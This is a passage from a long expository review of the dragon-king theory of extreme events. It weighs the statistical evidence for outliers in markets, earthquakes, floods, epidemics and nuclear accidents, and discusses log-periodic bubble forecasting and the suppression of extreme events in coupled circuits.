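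The first part of this reply is sound, because a test cannot detect a special population if that population is also used to build the null model. The second part changes the original claim. One per cent of the drawdowns is about 15 events in 29 years, which could plausibly be crashes. Ten per cent is about 154, or five a year, which is too many for all of them to be Nasdaq crashes. A single heavy-tailed distribution would explain a departure that begins so early just as well.

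Daily losses give another, independent reason to expect drawdowns to have a heavy tail. By Sornette's own account, daily losses on the Dow Jones index follow a power law, and a drawdown is at least as large as the worst daily loss in it. If losses on the Nasdaq behave similarly, the tail of its drawdowns cannot keep falling almost exponentially. Johansen and Sornette's null model was therefore likely to fail for the largest drawdowns whether or not crashes have a special cause.

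Wheatley and Sornette's study is stronger because its null model is a power law, with α between 4.1 and 4.8. They used American and European stock index futures from 2005 to 2011, sampled every 30 seconds, and allowed a drawdown to continue through small rises. They also divided each drawdown by the previous day's volatility, so that an ordinary fall in a turbulent month would not look extreme. The number of outliers sometimes depended on judgement, and for the S&P 500 contract it could have been anything from none to seven.

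The largest drawdowns in the eight contracts with outliers fell on only two days, so they are not eight independent findings. In the five European contracts, the largest drawdown came on 7 July 2005, the day of the London bombings. In the three American ones, it came on 6 May 2010, during the "flash crash", which Wheatley and Sornette attribute to an instability in trading itself. The bombings were an outside shock, so only the flash crash clearly fits Sornette's idea of an event that a system produces itself.

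Wheatley and Sornette also disputed an earlier conclusion that the crash of 19 October 1987 was not an outlier among daily returns on the Dow. After an adjustment for volatility, the second-largest fall, in October 1989, was nearly as large, and they argued that it masked the 1987 crash. Testing the six largest falls together against the top 200 gave p = 0.04, but they had chosen six after looking at the graph. One of the six came on the first trading day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they could not explain two others. Falls with such different origins look more like a tail that gets heavier than a single special class of event.

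### Insured losses and electricity prices

Whether the largest insured losses from American catastrophes look like outliers also depends on which events are fitted. Janczura and Weron tested losses above $5 million. A power law fitted to the larger of these had an α of 0.97 and left no outliers. An earlier study had fitted all the losses of the 1990s and found an α about twice as high, which made the two largest look like outliers. With an α of 0.97, the largest loss has an 11% chance of being at least ten times the second largest. Doubling α cuts that chance to about 1%.

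The tail fit is more sensible, since the fit to all losses described the large ones poorly. But the dataset has fewer than 500 losses, so the top 1% contains only about five, and a dragon-king would have to be enormous to stand out clearly. The losses also come from storms, earthquakes and a terrorist attack, which share no mechanism that could amplify the losses, so the data are a better test of how insurers should model large claims than of Sornette's theory.

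Electricity prices gave a result more favourable to the dragon-king hypothesis, although Janczura and Weron, who studied them, are sceptics. They examined prices for each hour of the day in Germany and New South Wales from 2007 to 2009. According to Sornette and Ouillon, dragon-kings appeared systematically in the Australian data, even with the null model fitted only to the tail, but hardly at all in the German data.

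There is a plausible mechanism for extreme electricity prices. Suppliers normally use their cheapest power stations first. A small increase in demand therefore barely affects the price when demand is low, but can make it jump when demand is high and the next unit of power comes from an expensive station. Electricity is also hard to store, so some buyers bid the maximum price the market allows to secure their supply. This normally costs them little, because every buyer pays the common market price rather than their own bid. But when power is scarce, such bids can help push the common price to extreme levels.

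The test finds outliers in only one of the two markets, so it does not find them everywhere. But the 24 hourly series from each market are not independent, because a heatwave or a failed power station affects many hours at once. Analysts could strengthen the case by predicting which hours belong to the special population from records of demand and spare capacity, without looking at prices.

### Characteristic earthquakes

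The null model for earthquakes is the Gutenberg–Richter law, which says that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Each such increase also means that an earthquake releases about 32 times more energy. Proponents of characteristic earthquakes expect more earthquakes near one large size than the law predicts, because they think that a fault segment repeatedly breaks along its whole length and produces an earthquake of about the same size each time.

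The best-known example from Sachs and colleagues was Parkfield, California. They looked at earthquakes from 1972 to 2009 in the aftershock zone of the 2004 Parkfield earthquake. Extrapolating from the smaller earthquakes, they expected the largest to have a magnitude of about 5.65. Its magnitude was 5.95, and they took the difference as a sign that it was a characteristic earthquake.

The difference of 0.3 in magnitude is too small to show much. About one earthquake should reach the extrapolated magnitude in the period, and under the Gutenberg–Richter law, half as many should reach 5.95. The expected number at 5.95 or above is therefore 0.5, which gives about a 40% chance of at least one. Sachs and colleagues also defined the zone by the aftershocks of the earthquake they were testing, and those aftershocks may dominate the catalogue.

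Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, used a zone that other seismologists had proposed before the 2004 earthquake. Earthquakes there from 1967 to 2005 stayed within the 95% limits of the Gutenberg–Richter law. This test is fairer but has limited statistical power, because a 39-year record can contain only one or two magnitude 6 earthquakes, and starting in 1967 leaves out the 1966 Parkfield earthquake. Kagan and colleagues also point out that seismologists had defined the characteristic event so loosely that almost any earthquake between magnitudes 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 km would have matched at least one published description.

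Main and Naylor warned that a wide gap between the largest earthquake and the next largest is easy to misread. A main shock is typically about 1.2 magnitudes larger than its biggest aftershock and so releases some 60 times more energy, which makes every sequence appear to contain a dragon-king. Helmstetter and Sornette had shown in 2003 that this gap needs no special mechanism, because it follows from the Gutenberg–Richter law combined with the tendency of larger earthquakes to trigger more aftershocks. Main and Naylor concluded that the evidence for characteristic earthquakes was far from compelling but did not rule them out.

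Forecasts were a harder test of the idea. If fault segments break at fairly regular intervals, those that have been quiet for a long time should be due for a large earthquake. McCann and colleagues rated zones on this basis in 1979, but over the following years large earthquakes were more frequent in the zones they had rated as low risk. Nishenko then published a more precise version, and earthquakes after 1989 did not support it either. Kagan and colleagues report that forecasts of this type around the Pacific did worse than ones that assumed earthquakes occur at random, though they credit Nishenko with making testable forecasts.

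The same assumptions did harm in Japan. Before the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, official hazard calculations divided the plate boundary into segments. Sornette and Ouillon say that this made a magnitude 9.0 earthquake seem essentially impossible there. The rupture ran through several of the supposed segment boundaries and reached 9.0. A theory that large earthquakes are special can therefore lead people to underestimate the hazard if it also sets a maximum size for them.

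### Dragon-king earthquakes

Li and colleagues accept most of this criticism and distinguish dragon-kings from characteristic earthquakes. A dragon-king earthquake need not recur, stay on one segment or have a typical size. It only has to be an outlier from the Gutenberg–Richter law and come from an amplifying mechanism. The failed forecasts therefore don't count against the theory, but this definition also drops the features that made those forecasts possible.

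Li and colleagues' most specific physical argument comes from simulations of rupture on a uniform fault. Some ruptures stop on their own soon after they start, and these probably reach a magnitude of no more than about 6 to 6.5. Others release enough energy to continue until they meet a strong barrier. In a theory that Sornette and others published in 2024, only the first kind follows the Gutenberg–Richter law. Li and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the two kinds can be told apart using earthquake catalogues.

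Li and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Pisarenko and Sornette of 14 subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. It found a change in the distribution at a magnitude of about 8.1, which could indicate a separate class of great earthquakes. But later in the same paper, Li and colleagues list it among studies in which the largest earthquakes fall below the Gutenberg–Richter line. This downward bend suggests a limit on size rather than a mechanism that makes great earthquakes more common.

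Li and colleagues plotted the seismicity around the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 in 15 windows, with radii from 100 to 2,000 km and total lengths of 10 to 30 years. The earthquake stood out visually in every window except the largest. But all the windows were centred on Wenchuan, so each was sure to contain one enormous earthquake, and the smaller ones were unlikely to contain another of similar size. Critics of characteristic earthquakes would have predicted that the effect would disappear in a larger window, as it did. Li and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet run a targeted test.

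In 2025, Li and Sornette tested whether two earthquakes in northern China were statistical outliers. The Haicheng earthquake of February 1975 followed a dense swarm of foreshocks, and the authorities evacuated many people in time. The Tangshan earthquake of 1976 came without an official warning and killed nearly 240,000 people. Haicheng had p-values between 0.003 and 0.01 when compared with earlier earthquakes, and up to 0.09 when later ones were included. Tangshan's p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.05.

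These are the best statistical results so far for dragon-king earthquakes, but Li and Sornette advise caution because few earthquakes preceded either main shock. The choice of cases also weakens the results. A p-value of 0.01 would be strong evidence if the region had been chosen at random, but these were two of the most destructive earthquakes in a large country, and both were famous before anyone tested them. Applying the same rules to every dense cluster in a national catalogue would show how often they flag a dragon-king, and whether they do so more often than in simulated catalogues that contain none.

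Li and Sornette have a fair reply to the negative results. A test may fail to reject the Gutenberg–Richter law only because the test is weak, and a catalogue for a whole region mixes faults of many kinds. Two models support this concern. In *Gutenberg Richter and Characteristic Earthquake Behavior in Simple Mean-Field Models*, small faults produce a pure power law, while faults above a critical area also break completely from time to time, with no earthquakes of intermediate size. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Model of Characteristic Earthquakes* treats the Gutenberg–Richter law as a property of large regions and notes that many single faults follow a power law only for small events.

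Both sides could then be right. Suppose every fault sometimes breaks along its whole length, and there are many small faults and few large ones. The sizes of these complete breaks could together follow a smooth power law, even though the earthquakes on any single large fault do not. The regional law would still give a good estimate of the number of great earthquakes in the region, but a town beside one large fault could face a much higher risk than you would estimate from that fault's small earthquakes.

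Researchers outside Sornette's circle have rarely tested the hypothesis directly. The review *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) presents it as an alternative to both the Gutenberg–Richter law and characteristic earthquakes. The review also reports that catalogues generally follow the Gutenberg–Richter law without the expected bump, and that nobody has firmly established a pattern in magnitudes that forecasters could use.

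### Fires, eruptions, floods and epidemics

Sachs and colleagues found no sign of dragon-kings in the landslide and wildfire records they reviewed. Computer models of forest fires, however, do produce them. When sparks are rare in these models, fuel builds up, and fires that cross the whole forest occur much more often than the power law for smaller fires predicts. Real forests have roads, rivers, changing weather and firefighters, any of which could break up the fuel or stop a fire.

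Volcanic eruptions also follow a power law. Tambora ejected about 150 cubic kilometres of material in 1815, and Toba about 2,800 cubic kilometres some 73,000 years ago, yet Sornette and Ouillon say both lie on the line fitted to smaller eruptions. If anything, the largest eruptions are rarer than the power law predicts. But Main and Naylor note that some individual volcanoes have eruptions of a characteristic size, so whether dragon-kings appear may again depend on whether one studies a single volcano or all of them together.

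The evidence on floods is inconclusive. Sachs and colleagues studied the largest flood of each year on the Colorado River in the Grand Canyon from 1921 to 1962. A standard curve fitted all of these floods except the largest. They then added a flood of 8,800 cubic metres per second from 1884 and one of 14,000 from more than a thousand years ago. A power law seemed to fit the three largest floods, and they concluded that none was a dragon-king.

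Sornette and Ouillon object that the comparison mixes records of different lengths. With α = 2, the largest flood in a 1,400-year record should be nearly six times as large as the largest in a 42-year record, simply because the record is longer. Adding the ancient flood to the short record therefore makes that flood look extraordinary. Sachs and colleagues partly allowed for this by plotting the two older floods with estimated return periods of 112 and 1,400 years, but each estimate rests on a single flood. The largest flood between 1921 and 1962 might still be a dragon-king, but Sornette and Ouillon say that only a proper test could settle it.

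Wheatley and Sornette have a similar problem with epidemics. They fitted a power law with α of about 1.05 to outbreaks since 1960 and used it to judge the largest outbreaks since 1900, most of which came before 1960. They plausibly explain how the 1918 influenza pandemic was amplified, with troop movements spreading the virus and wartime censorship preventing a proper response. But sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have changed how epidemics spread, so the earlier outbreaks could be too large for the modern curve even if they were not unusual in their own time.

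One of their p-values is also hard to explain. They added a cholera outbreak that killed 10,276 people in Egypt in 1947 to 167 modern outbreaks with between 300 and 10,000 deaths, and report p = 0.002 from the DK-test for a single outlier. With α at 1.05, a p-value that low would require the largest outbreak to be roughly 370 times the size of the second largest, but the largest in this sample is at most about 34 times the size of the smallest.

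## Whether dragon-kings can be predicted or prevented

Sornette cares about the difference between dragon-kings and other extremes largely because he thinks it offers a chance of warning. Sornette's argument has three steps:

1. Dragon-kings tend to occur near tipping points, where a small further change in a slowly moving condition alters how the whole system behaves.
2. A system that approaches a tipping point changes in ways that people can measure.
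3. An extreme draw from a power law has no such approach, because only its size sets it apart from small events. Dragon-kings are therefore predictable when other extremes are not.

The claim about measurable changes has a clear basis in theory. Let x be a system's distance from equilibrium. Suppose that it returns at a rate k while random disturbances of strength s keep pushing it away:

dx/dt = −kx + s · (random noise).

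A single disturbance then shrinks as e^(−kt), the variance of x settles at s²/(2k), and two measurements a time τ apart have a correlation of e^(−kτ). At many tipping points, k falls to zero. If k drops from 1 to 0.1 per day, recovery takes ten times as long, the variance grows tenfold, and the correlation between one day and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Sornette and Ouillon list all these signs, along with flickering and growing coherence across space. *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system* (Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment that found such signs in laboratory yeast populations.

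### Where the argument can fail

Sornette says only that dragon-kings are often associated with tipping points. Sornette and Ouillon concede that some may depend solely on the system's size and occur at random times. In that case, researchers could estimate how often they occur but not predict when the next one would happen.

Some sudden changes also come without the usual signs. A large enough shock can push a system into a new state while k is still high. Sornette (2026), in *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, describes a subtler case, in which a stable system temporarily magnifies a small disturbance. Two equations are enough to show how:

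dx/dt = −x + gy and dy/dt = −2y.

Left alone, both quantities decay to zero, at rates of 1 and 2 that do not depend on g. But if y starts at 1 and x at 0, x first rises to g/4. With g = 40 it reaches 10, so this small disturbance is enough to change the system in kind if that happens whenever x passes 5. Monitoring for slower recovery would give no warning, because the recovery rates stay the same. The variance could still give a warning, because random noise in y would make x fluctuate more as g rose.

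Warnings can also occur even if no event follows. The variance s²/(2k) quadruples if outside disturbances become twice as strong, even when the system is no closer to a tipping point. A system can also approach a tipping point and then move away again.

The claim that power-law extremes are unpredictable is doubtful too. A power law describes only the sizes of events, not what happens before them. Even the sandpile's avalanches are predictable in principle. The argument is therefore a reason to look for warning signs in a particular system, but those signs are useful only if forecasts based on them prove accurate.

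### The log-periodic power law

Sornette's main forecasting tool is a formula for a signal y, such as a price or the sound energy from a cracking material, in the period before a critical time:

y(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β · {1 + C · cos[ω · ln(t_c − t) + φ]}.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | The critical time, when the bubble or the material should reach its end |
| A | The value of y at t_c |
| B | The size of the rise towards A; negative for a rising price |
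| β | The exponent that sets how sharply the rise accelerates |
| C | The size of the oscillations relative to the rise |
| ω | The frequency of the oscillations in the logarithm of the time left |
| φ | A shift that sets where the oscillations start |

With β between 0 and 1, y climbs ever more steeply but stays finite at t_c. This is the same kind of self-accelerating growth as the stress in a thinning bar. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as t_c approaches. From one peak to the next, the time left until t_c shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω), or about 2.7 for a typical ω of 6.36. If one peak comes 270 days before t_c, the next come about 100, 37 and 14 days before it. The formula is attractive mainly because these shortening intervals appear to count down to t_c.

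For markets, Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette derived the formula from a model in which traders copy their neighbours. The strength of imitation, relative to each trader's own random opinions, plays the part of coupling relative to heterogeneity. As imitation approaches a critical strength, a crash becomes more likely, and investors hold on to their shares only if prices rise fast enough to compensate for the risk. If h(t) is the chance of a crash per unit of time and κ is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy, the price p must rise by

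dp/p = κ · h(t) · dt.

If h grows as (t_c − t)^(β−1), integrating it gives the power law for the logarithm of the price. The waves come from also assuming that traders form groups within larger groups. Brée and Joseph (2013) point out in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* that the model's inventors did not justify the assumption that imitation rises smoothly to its critical strength.

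The model also allows a bubble to end without a crash. If the price rises from p₀ to p_c by the critical time, the chance of getting there without a crash is (p₀/p_c)^(1/κ). If the price doubles and a crash would cut it by 30% (κ = 0.3), that chance is about 10%. Sornette therefore says that his method predicts the end of a bubble, which may be a plateau or a slow decline, rather than a crash as such. This is consistent with the theory, but it makes a forecast harder to prove wrong.

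### Why the fit is fragile

For any given t_c, β, ω and φ, least squares gives the best A, B and C directly. A computer therefore has to search only for those four parameters, usually by trying a grid of starting points and adjusting the values from each to reduce the error. Analysts then treat the fit as a warning if β is between 0.15 and 0.51 and ω is between 4.8 and 7.9, the ranges that Johansen found before earlier crashes.

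The search for the best fit can get stuck in many places. When Brée and Joseph fitted the bubble before Hong Kong's 1989 crash, tiny changes in ω made the error jump up and down, so a search could easily miss the best value. Large changes in β and ω together, however, can leave the error almost the same. For the Hong Kong peak of March 2000, the best fit put the critical time 290 days after the end of the data, with a typical error of 711 index points. Another fit put it only 9 days after, with an error of 744. The second fit's error was only 5% larger, but its forecast was nine months earlier, and it was the only one of the two with β and ω in the accepted ranges.

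The result also depends on where the analyst thinks the bubble began. Johansen and Sornette fitted eight Hong Kong bubbles, and for four of them they started the data between two months and three years after the preceding low. Some of these choices were sensible, since prices had been flat for a long time before the 1978 bubble, but an analyst working in real time has to choose a start date without knowing when the crash will come.

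### Pressure tanks for rockets

The formula's most practical use has been in testing the carbon-composite pressure tanks that rockets carry. Engineers steadily raise the stress on a tank while sensors record the sounds of tiny cracks, so stress replaces time in the formula. The sound energy accelerates in bursts. Sornette reports excellent fits and says the European aerospace industry routinely uses the system to check the reliability of composite structures. He gives no count of correct forecasts or false alarms, so the claim is hard to assess independently.

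Tanks are a nearly ideal case for prediction. Engineers control the load and know that a tank will burst if they keep raising it, so they only need to predict the stress at which it will fail. They can also burst some tanks to check their forecasts and apply what they learn to others of the same design. None of this is possible with a stock market, where nobody knows in advance whether a crash is coming.

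### Forecasts of bubbles made in advance

A formula with seven adjustable parameters can fit many past price charts, so forecasts made before an event are much better evidence than fits made afterwards. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that a correct prediction supports a theory more strongly than a correct explanation does.

Most of the advance forecasts below come from Sornette's own 2009 account. The exception is in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1999), where Laloux and colleagues disclosed that one of them had bought $1 million of options in May 1995 based on a log-periodic forecast that Japanese government bonds would crash.

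| Issued | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By early May 1995 | Japanese government bonds would crash at the end of May | No crash |
| January 1999 | Japan's Nikkei index would rise 50% by the end of the year | It rose more than 49% |
| October 2007 | A bubble in an index of Chinese shares would end in early 2008 | The index fell 20% about a month later, and more than 65% over the next six months |
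| June 2008 | The rise in oil prices was a bubble near its end | The price peaked on 3 July 2008 |
| February 2009 | The price of insurance against defaults would crash between March and May | A success, according to Sornette |
| July 2009 | The Shanghai index would most likely crash between 17 and 27 July | Still open when Sornette wrote |

The Nikkei forecast is impressive because, according to Sornette, other forecasters expected the index to keep falling. But it was a forecast of a rise, so it isn't evidence that anyone can foresee crashes. The 2007 forecast was right about the direction, but the fall began before the predicted window. Laloux and colleagues also described a second advance forecast, which came true.

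A list of successful forecasts means little without a count of all the forecasts made. Brée and Joseph identified 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008, defining a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak. At that rate, someone who picked dates at random and predicted a crash within the year after each one would be right about a quarter of the time. Sornette's group took a step towards a proper count with its Financial Bubble Experiment, publishing documents at the start and end of a round of forecasts in 2010. But Sornette's 2026 paper, which presents his Financial Crisis Observatory as a model for other fields, does not report hit or false-alarm rates.

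### The dispute over fits made afterwards

Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, accepted that the S&P 500 index had oscillated roughly as the log-periodic model predicts before the crash of October 1987, but he doubted that this meant anything. Prices rarely move far from the previous day's close, so a chance run of rises followed by a chance run of falls can look like a wave. If the oscillations were in the expected price, as the model requires, they should also appear in the daily changes.

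He tested this on data from January 1980 to September 1987 and compared the result with 20 simulated random walks. One of the 20 produced an oscillating term as strong as the one in the real data, which is borderline evidence. When he ended the data in June 1986 instead, five of the 20 did. The best fit to the shortened data forecast a crash on 19 June 1986, two weeks after the data ended and 16 months before the actual crash.

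Sornette and Johansen (2001) replied in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that it was naive to remove the data closest to the critical time, where the signal should be strongest. This is a fair point about testing the theory, but a forecaster in June 1986 had no later data and would have raised a false alarm. If the pattern becomes reliable only in the final year or so, it can give at most about a year's warning.

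Feigenbaum also worried about false alarms. He picked a small fall in the index at random, a drop of 0.84% in December 1985, and found that a version of the formula fitted the preceding months well. A defender could reject this example because its β was 3.5, whereas the theory requires a value below 1. He also describes an earlier study he did with Freund, which is harder to dismiss. They found three log-periodic spells in real prices between 1980 and 1994, and 17 in a simulated random walk of 10,000 days. A random walk as long as the real record would have produced about six, so chance alone easily creates such patterns. Crashes did follow the three real spells much sooner than they followed the simulated ones, but three is a tiny sample.

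Brée and Joseph tested the accepted ranges on the 11 Hong Kong crashes, and the best fit had both β and ω in range for seven of them. Johansen and Sornette had set the ranges after studying most of these crashes, so only those of 1981, 2000 and 2007 offered a fresh test. Only the 2007 crash passed, with a critical time one day after the data ended, which Brée and Joseph count as a partial success. However, they had ended the data at the peak, which nobody could have identified at the time. The result would be more convincing if fits to data ending one, two and three months earlier had pointed to the same date.

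They also found that the curve sometimes fell in 18 of 30 published fits. The model rules this out, because investors who face a growing risk of a crash must always expect a rising price. Sornette and Zhou later required the curve to rise continually. Graf von Bothmer and Meister applied this requirement, along with a range for ω, to the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. Their method flagged only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by a crash within a year.

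Sornette and his colleagues have changed the method in response to criticism. In *A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*, Lin, Ren and Sornette (2009) revised the model so that prices tend to return to the curve after straying, a change relevant to Feigenbaum's complaint about chance waves. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) attribute several of the disputes to how fast the literature had developed, and describe what they consider best practice.

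But changes to the method make the older evidence harder to use. Johansen objected when former colleagues stopped requiring β to be below 1. They replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* (2003) that β identifies bubbles much less effectively than ω does. Yet Brée and Joseph found ω the hardest parameter to determine. Rapid, accelerating growth is probably a reasonable sign of danger, but the evidence that the waves help to date the end of a bubble seems weak.

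### Suppressing dragon-kings in a circuit

The best demonstration that dragon-kings can be predicted and prevented comes from an experiment by Cavalcante and colleagues, including Sornette. They built two nearly identical electronic circuits whose voltages and currents vary chaotically. The first circuit influences the second, but not the other way round. Most of the time the second copies the first almost perfectly. Occasionally, noise and small differences between their components drive the circuits out of step before they synchronize again. The researchers measured the size of each event by the largest gap between the two circuits.

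Event sizes between 0.04 and 1.8 follow a power law with α of about 1. The researchers call the events in a separate peak above 2.4 dragon-kings. They traced the largest events to a single state of the first circuit, in which both voltages and the current are zero. The circuit can't stay in this state for long, but while it is nearby, any small difference between the two circuits grows quickly. Events are larger when the circuit gets closer to this state and stays near it longer.

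This gave the researchers a warning sign. They measured the first circuit's distance from the zero state, which can reach about 4, and predicted a large event whenever it fell below 0.5. They chose this threshold by trial to minimize false predictions. During each warning, they nudged the second circuit towards the first. The nudges were 3% of the system's size and operated 1.5% of the time, yet they eliminated the largest events and left the small and medium ones unchanged.

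The experiment does not support the argument from tipping points, because the strength of the link between the circuits stayed fixed and no condition was drifting slowly towards a critical value. The warning came from knowing which state was dangerous. The dragon-kings were also no more frequent than the power law implied. There were about as many of them as the law would have placed beyond that size, and the circuits' physical limits had apparently squeezed these events into a narrow range. The researchers' theory also attributes the power law and the peak to the same instability near the zero state. So the case against predicting power-law extremes is weaker than step 3 assumes, because understanding the mechanism here would have made large events predictable even without a peak.

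Several features made control possible. Six quantities describe the two circuits completely, and the researchers knew the equations and could measure the first circuit's state in real time. One known state caused the largest events. The circuits ran long enough under constant conditions to produce many of these events, so the researchers could tune the threshold. A correction also took effect before the gap had grown. Markets and faults in the Earth's crust lack most or all of these features. Traders may also change their behaviour once they hear a forecast.

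Cavalcante and colleagues say it remains open whether researchers can easily find the dangerous states in other systems. Machine learning may help where a system's equations are unknown. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) describes how a type of neural network that learns a system's behaviour from data was used to suppress extreme events in several simulated systems, including a model of these two circuits. Such a network still needs suitable data, and few real systems have produced more than a handful of catastrophes.

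### A proposed observatory for geopolitical crises

In a June 2026 paper for the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, Sornette proposed extending this approach from markets to wars, unrest and collapses of political legitimacy. He suggested that news organisations build an observatory that combines news, social media, market prices and other public data. It would estimate how strongly a given shock would spread and publish risk maps for different kinds of shock, but would not try to predict the date of the next crisis.

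One proposed measure is the share of activity that earlier activity triggers. Suppose each post about a conflict leads to n more on average. A single outside event then produces 1/(1 − n) posts in total, which is 2 when n is 0.5 and 10 when n is 0.9. A rising n would mean the same news was causing a larger reaction. Sornette warns against simply applying the log-periodic formula to the volume of news or social media.

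Under the heading "Empirical validation", Sornette cites reports from April 2026 that Chinese groups were using AI and public data, such as satellite images and ship movements, to follow and anticipate American military operations in Iran. If the reports are right, public sources can reveal deliberate military preparations. Detecting a society's approach to a tipping point is a quite different task, and he gives no list of forecasts with their outcomes.

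His other example is the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, which he calls a global dragon-king. He argues that an observatory would have detected the growing links between military and energy news beforehand. But he argues this in hindsight, and he does not compare the crisis with a distribution of smaller ones. Testing the claim would require forecasts with stated probabilities, including forecasts for places where no crisis followed.

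### Prediction or robustness

Sornette and Ouillon say that the black-swan view "promotes an attitude of irresponsibility", and that accountability returns if experts can diagnose dragon-kings in advance. For example, a regulator who ignored good evidence of a bubble could not then blame bad luck.

Taleb draws a different conclusion from the limits of prediction. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, he advises people who face rare and very large losses to keep spare capacity instead of optimising, and to avoid relying on forecasts of remote events. He also objects to bonuses that reward managers for taking hidden risks. In his view, people are responsible for how exposed they are, whether or not the shock was predictable. A bank that borrows so much that a 20% fall in prices would ruin it has made a bad decision even if nobody can predict the fall. The charge of irresponsibility therefore seems unfair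 when aimed at Taleb, though it may apply to people who cite black swans as an excuse.

Whether permanent protection or a warning system is better depends on costs and error rates. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost 100. Permanent protection at a cost of 1 a year saves 2 on average, a net gain of 1. A warning system catches 60% of disasters and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years, and each alarm costs 5 to act on. It prevents average losses of 1.2 a year and costs 0.55, a net gain of 0.65, even though nearly nine in ten alarms are false. Permanent protection is better in this example, but the warning system would be better if protection cost 1.5 a year. If false alarms came in 25% of the other years, the warning system would be worse than doing nothing. The published record on bubbles lacks the false-alarm rates needed for this comparison.

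The two approaches can also work together. The circuit researchers switched their correction on only when needed because they assumed, for illustration, that running it constantly would take a lot of resources. Where constant protection takes few, there is little reason to wait for a warning. Sornette and Ouillon's main practical recommendation also depends less on forecasting than their criticism of the black-swan view might suggest. They want decision-makers to train on crisis simulators, as pilots train on flight simulators, because experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner found that people managing complex systems tend to miss side effects and to stop questioning their assumptions. Such training could help even if nobody can predict when the next crisis will come.

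## Nuclear accidents and other technological disasters

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their risk from past cases, so they calculate it from the design of the plant. Sornette and his colleagues compared such calculations with the cost of past accidents and concluded that engineers badly underestimate the worst ones. They also argue that the worst accidents are dragon-kings. Engineers could be underestimating these accidents even if none are dragon-kings, because an ordinary power law can also have a much heavier tail than engineers assume.

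### How engineers calculate the risk

The engineers' method is called probabilistic safety assessment. An analyst starts with an event that could begin an accident and lists the safety systems that would then have to work. Each combination of successes and failures is a path, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has three backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power

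0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^(−7)

times a year, or once in ten million years. Adding up all the paths that end with a damaged reactor core gives the core damage frequency. Later stages of the assessment estimate how much radiation would escape and whom it would harm.

If one generator failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, such as a flooded basement, the chance that all three fail rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. The plant then loses all power once in 100,000 years. The calculated total leaves out any accident path that nobody listed, however likely that path is.

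Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, acknowledge that safety assessments include estimates for failures with a shared cause. But they object that the assessments treat each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment, neglect cascading failures, and leave out deliberate acts and spent fuel pools. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 violated several of these assumptions, because one earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the same site.

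They then compared predicted accident rates with history. Assessments of light water reactors, the most common type, put the core damage frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The world had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the higher rate implies only 1 to 1.5 such accidents. There had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. This is weak evidence that the predicted rates were too low, since a true average of 1 to 1.5 would produce three or more accidents 8% to 19% of the time. The gap is wider for large releases of radiation, with about 0.1 expected and at least two observed. But Chernobyl's reactor was a different, graphite-moderated design. Excluding it leaves one release where 0.1 were expected, which has about a 10% chance of happening.

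Sornette and colleagues agree that such small numbers prove little, so they analyzed the costs of 99 accidents and lesser incidents. The costs followed a power law with an exponent α of about 0.7. Accidents costing more than a billion dollars were roughly a hundred times more frequent than the standard risk curves implied.

Specialists in safety assessment reply that the method is sound and that critics ignore its scope, since many studies cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the results of those studies are not estimates of the total risk, although people sometimes use them that way in political debates.

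### The accident record

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, expanded the record to 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014. They searched for sentences that combined a term such as "nuclear power" with a word such as "meltdown" or "spill", and checked each accident against a published source. They counted accidents anywhere in the fuel cycle, including mines and enrichment plants, that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage.

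They compared three measures of event size. The first is cost in 2013 dollars, which covers property, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. They had this for all 174 accidents. The second is the official International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7 and was available for 72. The third, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS), was available for only 33. It is defined as

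M = log₁₀(20R),

where R is the radiation released in terabecquerels (trillions of radioactive decays per second). Each extra point means ten times more radiation.

INES, the official severity scale for nuclear accidents, matches their costs poorly. Each level is meant to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity, but costs rise only about 2.7 times per level, and Fukushima would need a score of 10.6 to lie on the fitted line. Wheatley and colleagues therefore relied mainly on costs, and analysed only accidents that cost more than $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported.

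The rate of these accidents fell from about 0.016 per reactor per year in 1970, according to a fitted curve, to between 0.002 and 0.003 in 2014. Much of the fall came soon after Chernobyl in 1986, and the rate has been roughly stable since. With 388 reactors running, it amounts to about one accident a year. The estimate is imprecise because it includes accidents at other facilities but divides by the number of reactors alone. North America had three times the rate of Western Europe, though some of that difference could reflect reporting, since the newspaper articles used as sources were in English.

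### The change after Three Mile Island

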